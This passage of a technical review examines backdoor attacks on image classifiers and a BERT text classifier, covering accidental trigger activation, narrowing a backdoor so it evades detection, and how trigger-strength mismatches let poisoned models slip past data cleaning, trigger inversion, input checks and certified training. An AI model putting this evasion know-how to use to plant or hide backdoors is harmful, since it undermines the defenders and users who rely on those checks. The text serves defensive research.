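For example, let d be (0, 1) and w be (0.5, 2). A change that moves the features by 3d, or (0, 3), raises the target score by 6, whether or not a trigger caused it. This reasoning is correct but does not depend on poisoning, because a clean model also has a direction that leads from its other classes to the target class.

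### What a control would have to show

The paper reports that the planted trigger succeeds on clean models at about the rate of chance. It doesn't report how often the optimised perturbations succeed on clean models, and the inference depends on that rate.

A control would run the same search on unpoisoned models, with the same network, data, budget and target class. For the repaired models, the fair comparison is a clean model put through the same repair, since retraining can make a model easier or harder to fool. If perturbations succeeded on 80% of images in such a model, the 80.88% would not be evidence of a surviving backdoor, whereas a rate of 20% would mean that most of the effect came from something the poisoning left behind.

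The pixel budget must be small enough for a difference to show. At 8 steps, the plain attack succeeds on nearly every CIFAR-10 image for three of the four backdoors, so a backdoor could hardly raise the rate further. The paper gives both 8 and 32 steps as the standard budget of its guided search and doesn't specify which applies to the repaired models. The 74.22% for the input-aware backdoor suggests 32, because the plain attack did so badly on that backdoor at 8.

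Researchers could also remove the features' component along d. If the perturbations then stopped working but the model still recognised ordinary images of the target class, that would be much stronger evidence linking the perturbations to the backdoor than alignment alone.

The researchers say the strongest evidence they could still look for is a single perturbation that works on most images. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues used this property to distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks, which they described as changes that work on only one image. However, universal adversarial perturbations, which work across many images, also exist for clean models, so a test for such a perturbation would need the same control.

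In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) measured how similarly the neurons involved in a backdoor respond to triggered images before and after a model is repaired, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the unrepaired model scores 1. Many repaired models still scored high, although the planted trigger hardly ever worked on them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor lies dormant, and they reactivated it by adding the same small perturbation to the planted trigger in every image.

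Their scale includes a clean model, so it supports the idea that the backdoor survives better than success rates alone do. But it still measures how similar the activity is, not what that activity causes. Their attack also starts from the planted trigger, so it mainly helps the original attacker.

The evidence that triggers other than the attacker's can activate a backdoor therefore comes from the small masks in *Neural Cleanse*, the low rates that Qiao and colleagues found for other classes, and the clean classifiers in the user study. The 2026 perturbations may well exploit backdoors too, but the published numbers are not enough to distinguish this from the ordinary weakness of neural networks.

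### Activation by accident

People can also discover a backdoor without searching for it. The clearest measurements come from text classifiers. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The trigger was a 14-word sentence about having watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. They then inserted parts of that sentence into reviews from outside the target class. The table shows the percentage of these reviews that the models assigned to the target class.

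| Inserted text | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger sentence | 6.21 | 95.97 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90 | 94.41 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70 | 92.65 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77 | 39.59 |

In this case, comparison with the clean model clearly shows that the poisoning is responsible. Reviewers really write these fragments, so ordinary users would trigger the backdoor and have their reviews misclassified.

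Yang and colleagues call the average success rate of such fragments the false triggered rate. For trigger sentences, it ranged from 55% to 72% on three collections of reviews and was 88% and 99% on two collections used for detecting abusive comments. These figures don't measure how often people write such fragments.

To explain the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at attention scores, which show how much weight the network gives each word. In the backdoored model, nearly all the weight fell on the trigger sentence, and a fragment of it still received a large share. This fits the training data, where the trigger sentence always appeared whole, so the model never had to check for every word.

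An attacker can train a model to respond only to the full trigger. Yang and colleagues chose three trigger words, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and trained the model to respond when all three appeared. They also added correctly labeled texts that contained only two of the words. These texts had to come from every class, because otherwise the two words would have become a trigger themselves. The false triggered rate on film reviews fell from 63.85% to 8.35%, close to the clean model's error rate, while the full trigger still worked 95.66% of the time. Nguyen and Tran had used much the same approach to make their image triggers selective.

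Narrowing the backdoor has drawbacks. In these experiments, the attacker controlled training and changed only the vectors that represent the three trigger words. An attacker who can only poison the data could contribute similar texts but couldn't restrict what the victim's training changes. The narrow backdoor was also less durable in one case: after further training on clean film reviews, the version planted with the Yelp reviews worked only 40% of the time, while the backdoor based on a whole sentence still worked 96% of the time. In two other cases, the narrow backdoor survived.

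Four different sentences containing the three words each triggered the narrowed backdoor more than 95% of the time. The attacker had made the backdoor depend on which words appeared, but not on their order or the text around them.

People seldom type a rare trigger word by accident, but the word looks out of place. Yang and colleagues detected rare trigger words in at least 98% of the reviews by removing words one at a time and measuring how natural the remaining text was. A trigger that blends in with ordinary language is harder to spot but more likely to be set off by accident.

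For images, the accidental activations that Dao and colleagues described can expose an attacker in the same way. A user who causes a single odd prediction learns little from it, because it looks like any other mistake. But someone who collects such errors could notice what the inputs have in common.

### Triggers for models that nobody poisoned

Some attacks need no poisoning at all. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) presents CleanSheet, which uses substitute models to compute triggers from clean training data, then applies them to the victim's model. Unlike universal adversarial perturbations, CleanSheet relies on robust features, which still indicate a class after small changes to the image. If the training data contains strong enough robust features, they can have the same effect as a planted trigger.

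Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, assume even less. Their attacker has neither the training data nor the model's parameters, and can only submit images and see the outputs. A genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, looks for changes in brightness, colour or shape that make a classifier respond differently to two groups of inputs. The attacker then uses these differences to tell which group an input belongs to. Cerreta and Costa used this method to make a classifier of handwritten digits tell letters apart, and to turn a commercial-grade filter for explicit images into a rough classifier of people's demographic group.

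They call this a backdoor, but not in the sense used so far, because nobody taught the model a hidden rule. The behaviour is a side effect of ordinary training, and anyone who finds it can use it.

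## Tests of defences when the triggers differ

A defender can clean the training data, inspect the finished model, check each input before the model classifies it, or train in a way that limits the effect of poisoned data. Data cleaning uses only the training trigger, input checks use only the test-time trigger, and someone inspecting a model may have neither. A difference between the two triggers can therefore weaken one defence and help another. Lin and colleagues measured this by running nine existing defences against triggers of varying strength.

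### Cleaning the training data

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering both train a network on the suspect data and compare the features of images that share a label. If the poisoned images in a class have unusual features, the defender can remove them and train again.

Spectral Signatures finds the direction v in which a class's features vary most and gives each image x a score:

score(x) = ((φ(x) − μ)·v)²

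Here μ is the average of the class's features, and the defender removes the images with the highest scores. Suppose a class has 90 clean images with a value of 0 along v and 10 poisoned ones with a value of 10. The average is 1, so the clean images score 1 and the poisoned ones score 81. If the trigger moved the features by only 2, ordinary differences between images could easily be larger. Then v would follow one of those differences, and unusual clean images would get the highest scores.

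Activation Clustering splits each class's features into two groups and uses a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the groups separate. Early in training, Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside the examples whose loss falls fastest, because networks often learn a trigger sooner than they learn ordinary features.

All three methods need a training trigger that makes the poisoned images stand out from others with the same label. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found that poisoned images usually form a separate cluster, but that a defence relying on this can fail.

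The table shows recall, the percentage of poisoned images that a defence found, which Lin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. They did not report a result for Anti-Backdoor Learning with warping.

| Trigger | Spectral Signatures, strong in training | Spectral Signatures, weaker in training | Anti-Backdoor Learning, strong in training | Anti-Backdoor Learning, weaker in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
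| White square, opacity | 98.6 | 12.8 | 94.6 | 12.9 |
| Patch, width | 86.6 | 69.4 | 83.6 | 55.8 |
| Overlay, opacity | 88.0 | 53.7 | 95.0 | 0.3 |
| Wave, amplitude | 83.3 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 11.0 |
| JPEG compression | 69.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 0.1 |
| Warping | 86.0 | 76.0 | – | – |

Weakening the training trigger lowered recall every time, but by very different amounts. Spectral Signatures had its largest drop, from 98.6% to 12.8%, when the trigger's opacity in training was 0.4 instead of 0.9. With the other triggers, it still found more than half of the poisoned images. Recall fell more for Anti-Backdoor Learning, perhaps because a network takes longer to learn a faint trigger. The silhouette score in Activation Clustering fell for every trigger, from 0.53 to 0.15 for the white square but only from 0.58 to 0.45 for warping.

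These defences never use the test-time trigger, so a mismatch hides nothing from them. It helps the attacker because a stronger trigger at test time can make up for a weak one in training. In most of the tests with weaker training triggers, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The exceptions were the patch and warping triggers in the Spectral Signatures tests, which succeeded 82% and 73% of the time.

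Recall alone doesn't measure how much protection a defence gives. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the CIFAR-10 training set contains 2,500 poisoned images, so a recall of 98.6% leaves 35 of them and a recall of 12.8% leaves 2,180. Lin and colleagues don't report how well the attack works after retraining on the remaining images, or how many clean images each defence removed. A filter that removed a random half of the training set would have a recall of about 50%, close to that of Spectral Signatures for weak JPEG compression.

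### Inspecting the finished model

Trigger inversion searches a model for a small pattern that sends most images to one class. This is easier when a backdoor responds to more than its training trigger, because the search can succeed by finding any pattern that works. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that inversion methods won nine of the eleven rounds of the TrojAI competition, but that nobody had properly explained why they did so well.

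Zhu and colleagues measured how much a trigger can change before it stops working. For each triggered image, they searched for the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that altered the prediction. The average size of that change is the trigger effective radius. A small radius means the model's output changes sharply around triggered inputs.

They compared ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten clean and ten backdoored models for each. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. *Neural Cleanse* detected attacks with a larger radius more easily. The radius accounted for 60% of the variation between attacks (r² = 0.60), though this figure is rough because there were only ten attacks.

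The explanation is that inversion starts from a random pattern and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the target class's probability. As a toy example, suppose all patterns lie on a line 100 units long and the search moves 5 units at a time. If the probability rises towards the trigger over a stretch 20 units wide, one random start in five lands in that stretch, and the next steps lead towards the trigger. If the stretch is only 1 unit wide, one start in a hundred lands in it, and the next step jumps past the trigger. A search with smaller steps would take much longer and could settle on some other pattern first.

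Zhu and colleagues prove versions of this argument for simplified functions, including one-dimensional functions made of straight segments. The proofs don't cover real networks, but they agree with the measurements. The argument also fits the margin condition in *Lilith*. In that condition, a larger L means that scores can change faster, so the trigger can vary less.

In the attacks they studied, backdoors often tolerated more noise on the trigger than the model's ordinary task tolerated on its own features. Zhu and colleagues think this is because most triggers are simple shapes. They also showed that a backdoor doesn't need this tolerance. Poisoned data alone could produce a backdoor with a much smaller radius that still worked with its own trigger, and *Neural Cleanse* and three other inversion methods then mostly failed to find it. (In the abstract on the conference's website, Zhu and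 colleagues write that their method reduces the rate of change around the trigger, but the paper's theorems and experiments show that it increases it.)

If a very narrow backdoor tolerates less noise than the ordinary task does, a defender can destroy it by adding noise to the training data while the model still learns the task. Compressing the trigger or capturing it with a camera would presumably disable such a backdoor too, but a test that reuses the exact training trigger would not show this.

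Lin and colleagues tested inversion on models trained with white squares of different opacity. They used *Neural Cleanse*, which flags a model when its anomaly index is above 2, and FeatureRE, which also compares features inside the network and flags a model when its score is below −0.75.

| Opacity in training | Attack success rate (%) | *Neural Cleanse* index | Size of the recovered mask | FeatureRE score |
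|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 593 | −0.89 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 593 | −0.89 |
| 0.4 | 67.7 | 25.1 | 405 | −0.93 |
| 0.5 | 95.1 | 70.1 | 261 | −0.80 |
| 0.7 | 99.2 | 39.6 | 241 | −0.53 |
| 1.0 | 99.7 | 29.8 | 341 | −0.57 |

They conclude that backdoors trained with weak triggers are easier to detect, while strong triggers produce more exclusive backdoors that are harder to recover. This agrees with the findings on effective radius, since a model trained on a faint square also responds to bolder ones.

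The FeatureRE scores support the conclusion. On average, it flagged every model trained at an opacity of 0.5 or below and missed every model trained at 0.6 or above. The evidence from *Neural Cleanse* is much weaker. Its index fell from 70.1 to 29.8, which is still far above the threshold, so the method easily detected the strongly trained model. The index also varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 59.3 at an opacity of 0.5, and in another set of runs it peaked at an opacity of 0.7 instead.

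Lin and colleagues also write that both methods recovered a trigger from models trained at 0.2 and 0.3, where the planted trigger itself did not work. But a mask of size 593 covers more than half of a CIFAR-10 image, if it has one value per pixel. A patch that large can make a model assign images to almost any class by hiding their content. The *Neural Cleanse* index for these models is also near the threshold. FeatureRE flagged them clearly, but the table has no clean models for comparison, so it is unclear whether FeatureRE found traces of the poisoning or would give an unpoisoned model a similar score.

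One adaptation of *Neural Cleanse* to mismatched triggers searches for patterns that also work at a lower opacity. For the model trained at opacity 0.5, the recovered mask shrank from 166 to 88, but the masks for classes that nobody had attacked also shrank, so the target class stood out less. For the model trained at opacity 0.6, the anomaly index fell from 43.7 to 0.5, so the adapted version missed a backdoor that the original had found. The adapted version also requires the defender to know which opacity the attacker chose.

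### Checking inputs before classification

Input checks assume that the test-time trigger is strong enough to dominate the prediction. STRIP blends the input with several clean images. The predicted class of an ordinary image changes with the blend, while a strong trigger keeps producing the target class. Scale-Up multiplies pixel values by increasing factors and flags inputs that keep their class. Unlike the flipping and shrinking defence of Li and colleagues, neither method requires the trigger to have the same pixels or position as in training.

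Lin and colleagues trained models with the strongest version of each trigger and then weakened it at test time. When they lowered the opacity of a white square from 1.0 in training to 0.7 in use, the AUC of Scale-Up fell from 0.96 to 0.62 and that of STRIP from 0.99 to 0.80, while the attack still succeeded 91.62% of the time. The table gives the points they marked in their plots for all six kinds of trigger.

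| Trigger, weaker in use | Attack success rate in the Scale-Up test (%) | AUC of Scale-Up | Attack success rate in the STRIP test (%) | AUC of STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 91.6 | 0.61 | 75.1 | 0.59 |
| Patch | 86.0 | 0.73 | 86.0 | 0.64 |
| Overlay | 95.5 | 0.84 | 95.5 | 0.84 |
| Wave | 82.4 | 0.70 | 58.9 | 0.55 |
| JPEG compression | 83.6 | 0.72 | 83.6 | 0.51 |
| Warping | 92.5 | 0.83 | 92.5 | 0.50 |

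Some of the lower scores could come from triggers that simply failed. An image whose trigger has no effect looks clean to a detector, and missing it does no harm, but it still counts against the AUC. For the white square, about 8% of the triggered images did not end up in the target class. If Scale-Up had done as well as before on the other 92% and had guessed on these, its AUC would be

0.92 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.5 ≈ 0.92

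Failed triggers therefore explain only a small part of the fall to 0.62. The comparison is less clear for the other triggers, because Lin and colleagues give exact full-strength figures only for the white square. An AUC of 0.50 for warping may mean that STRIP can't detect warping at any strength.

STRIP's performance probably falls because blending dilutes the trigger. A model trained on an opaque square responds poorly to faint ones, so when STRIP mixes another picture into an image whose square is already weakened, the square becomes too faint to activate the backdoor. The prediction then changes from blend to blend, as it does for a clean image.

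If this is right, the opposite mismatch should help the defender, because a trigger that is faint in training and bold in use should survive a good deal of blending. Lin and colleagues did not test this, since they used only models trained at the highest trigger strength.

They also tested Februus, which tries to clean inputs by removing the region that most influenced the prediction and filling in the gap. When the flower trigger was opaque in training but had an opacity of 0.5 in use, the attack still succeeded about 50% of the time after cleaning, and accuracy on the cleaned images fell to about 50%.

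### Training with a guarantee

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tried to make poisoned data harmless without identifying it. The method copies the training set many times, adds different random noise to every image in each copy, and trains one model per copy. The models then vote on each test input. *RAB* proves that if the trigger patterns in the training data are small enough, removing them would not have changed the result of the vote.

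Let δ_i be the change that the attacker made to training image i, Ω the pattern on the test input, and σ the spread of the noise. Let p_A be a lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's share. The result holds whenever

√(Σ ‖δ_i‖²) < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier.

The bound limits only the changes to the training images. The test pattern Ω affects the bound through the votes, but Ω can be any size and doesn't have to resemble any δ_i. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the matched-trigger assumption, even though Weber and colleagues define a backdoor attack as using the same pattern in training and in use. Lin and colleagues incorrectly describe the bound as a limit on the test-time trigger.

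The guarantee doesn't ensure that the winning class is correct. If Ω would cause an error in models trained without the patterns, it still causes one. The guarantee also doesn't cover changed labels, because the comparison is with a training set that lacks the patterns but keeps the attacker's labels. In a dirty-label attack, it therefore removes the effect of the trigger but not the effect of the mislabelled pictures. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not stop attacks that only flip labels.

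The bound also tightens quickly as the attacker poisons more images. If r images carry the same pattern δ, the limit on its size is

‖δ‖ < (σ / 2√r) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Weber and colleagues used 1,000 models and σ = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the statistical margin they allow keeps p_A at about 0.993, which gives these limits:

| Poisoned images | Largest pattern the guarantee covers |
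|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 |

Their own patterns had a size of 0.1, and they adapted pretrained models using 50 images, or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training data. With a one-pixel trigger, the method correctly classified 42.9% of the triggered images that an ordinary model had misclassified, and it could guarantee the answer for 24.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 59.9% to 56.7%.

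Lin and colleagues tested the method against far larger triggers. When the white square had an opacity of 0.3 in training, the method cut the attack success rate by 80% at every test-time trigger strength. When the training opacity was 0.5, attacks with strong test-time triggers still succeeded more than 98% of the time.

The guarantee almost certainly covered neither case. At an opacity of 0.3, a white square changes a mid-grey pixel by 0.15 in each of the three colour channels, so even a one-pixel pattern has a size of 0.26. With 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images) poisoned, the guarantee only covers patterns up to a size of about 0.01. Five times as much noise would raise that limit only to 0.05.

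The success at 0.3 was therefore probably an ordinary effect of the noise. If Lin and colleagues also used σ = 0.2, a square at 0.3 changes a pixel by 0.15, which is less than the typical noise, while a square at 0.5 changes it by 0.25, which is more. The noise level isn't an exact threshold, because the network can average over many pixels and images, but a fainter square is harder to learn from noisy pictures.

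The defence required Lin and colleagues to train 1,000 models for each poisoned dataset, so they tested it only on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. It also lowered clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points, a larger loss than Weber and colleagues saw in their small experiments.

### Defences at several stages

Changing the trigger's strength to get past one defence can make the attack easier for another to detect. In the tests with the white square, a training opacity of 0.4 hid most of the poisoned images from Spectral Signatures, but both inversion methods flagged a model trained at that opacity. Training at full opacity got past FeatureRE, but the data-cleaning defences found nearly all the poisoned images at that strength or slightly below it. Adding noise during training, as RAB does, disables faint training triggers, which pushes an attacker towards the strong ones that data cleaning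 finds most easily.

This suggests that a defender should combine stages, but the results don't prove that a combination would work. The published recall figures for the square cover training opacities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, so some opacities in between may work fairly well against both cleaning and FeatureRE. The tests also don't cover input checks on models trained with a weak trigger.

Defences can also interfere with each other. Lin and colleagues warn that after incomplete cleaning, a model might learn a weaker backdoor that later checks are less likely to detect. Even removing 98.6% of the poisoned images would leave 35 in CIFAR-10, and nobody has measured what inversion finds in a model trained on data that still contains them. Lin and colleagues discuss defences at several stages but leave testing them to future work.

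Few other researchers have studied combinations. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it. Fewer than 5% combine stages, and fewer than 1% cover every stage. Their own experiments compare individual defences, so they don't show how a combination would perform against triggers of different strengths either.

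### Unmatched triggers in recent benchmarks

Large benchmarks could answer some of these questions, but most don't vary the trigger between training and use. Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments on 16 methods for repairing models and found that most newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones. They varied the attack, the dataset, the network and the poisoning rate, but trigger strength isn't among the variables they list. Their benchmark therefore doesn't settle whether other triggers still work after a repair, the question raised in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

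Abad and colleagues come closer, because one of the five attacks in their benchmark is *Narcissus*, whose standard version triples the trigger's strength at test time. On CIFAR-100, the two best defences reduced the success rate of simpler attacks to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against *Narcissus*, the defences that reduced attack success the most also cut clean accuracy below 10%. Trap and Replace balanced the two better, with an attack success rate of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

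The difference in trigger strength may have contributed to these results, but this comparison can't isolate its effect. *Narcissus* also keeps its labels correct and uses a trigger that resembles the target class, which could make it harder to remove even at a constant strength. To separate the causes, researchers would have to test the same attack against the same defences with matched and unmatched trigger strengths.

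Abad and colleagues also found that Spectral Signatures and Scale-Up often preserved clean accuracy but left the attack working. So these two defences have problems beyond the weak triggers Lin and colleagues used against them. Only about 58% of the 183 papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Researchers still test BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, more often than any other attacks.

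*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, October 2026) measures the training trigger and the trigger in use separately. It compares the traces that ten attacks leave in images, features and model parameters. Three of the attacks use a weaker trigger in training than in use. For *Narcissus* on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel was about 16 steps out of 255 in training and 48 in use. A common measure of visual similarity to the original image, on which identical images score 1, was 0.82 in training and 0.53 in use. Reporting only one trigger's figures would be misleading about how visible the attack is.

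Tajalli and colleagues' results also help explain the conflicting evidence on *Narcissus*. Yang and colleagues could make the attack work only 50.1% of the time with 500 poisoned images. With the tripled trigger, Tajalli and colleagues reached 98.9% on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.3%. That makes it more likely that Yang and colleagues left out the tripling, though Tajalli and colleagues' success rate was only 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

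No attack left only small traces. Triggers that barely changed the image often produced clear differences inside the model, which is another reason to expect more from several defences than from one. But a small trace can also mean that the attack has failed. When Tajalli and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate of the colour-reduction attack on Imagenette from 5% to 0.3%, the measured distance between the features of clean and triggered images fell from 1.34 to 0.04, but the attack's success rate also fell from 73.6% to 1%, so there was hardly any backdoor to detect.
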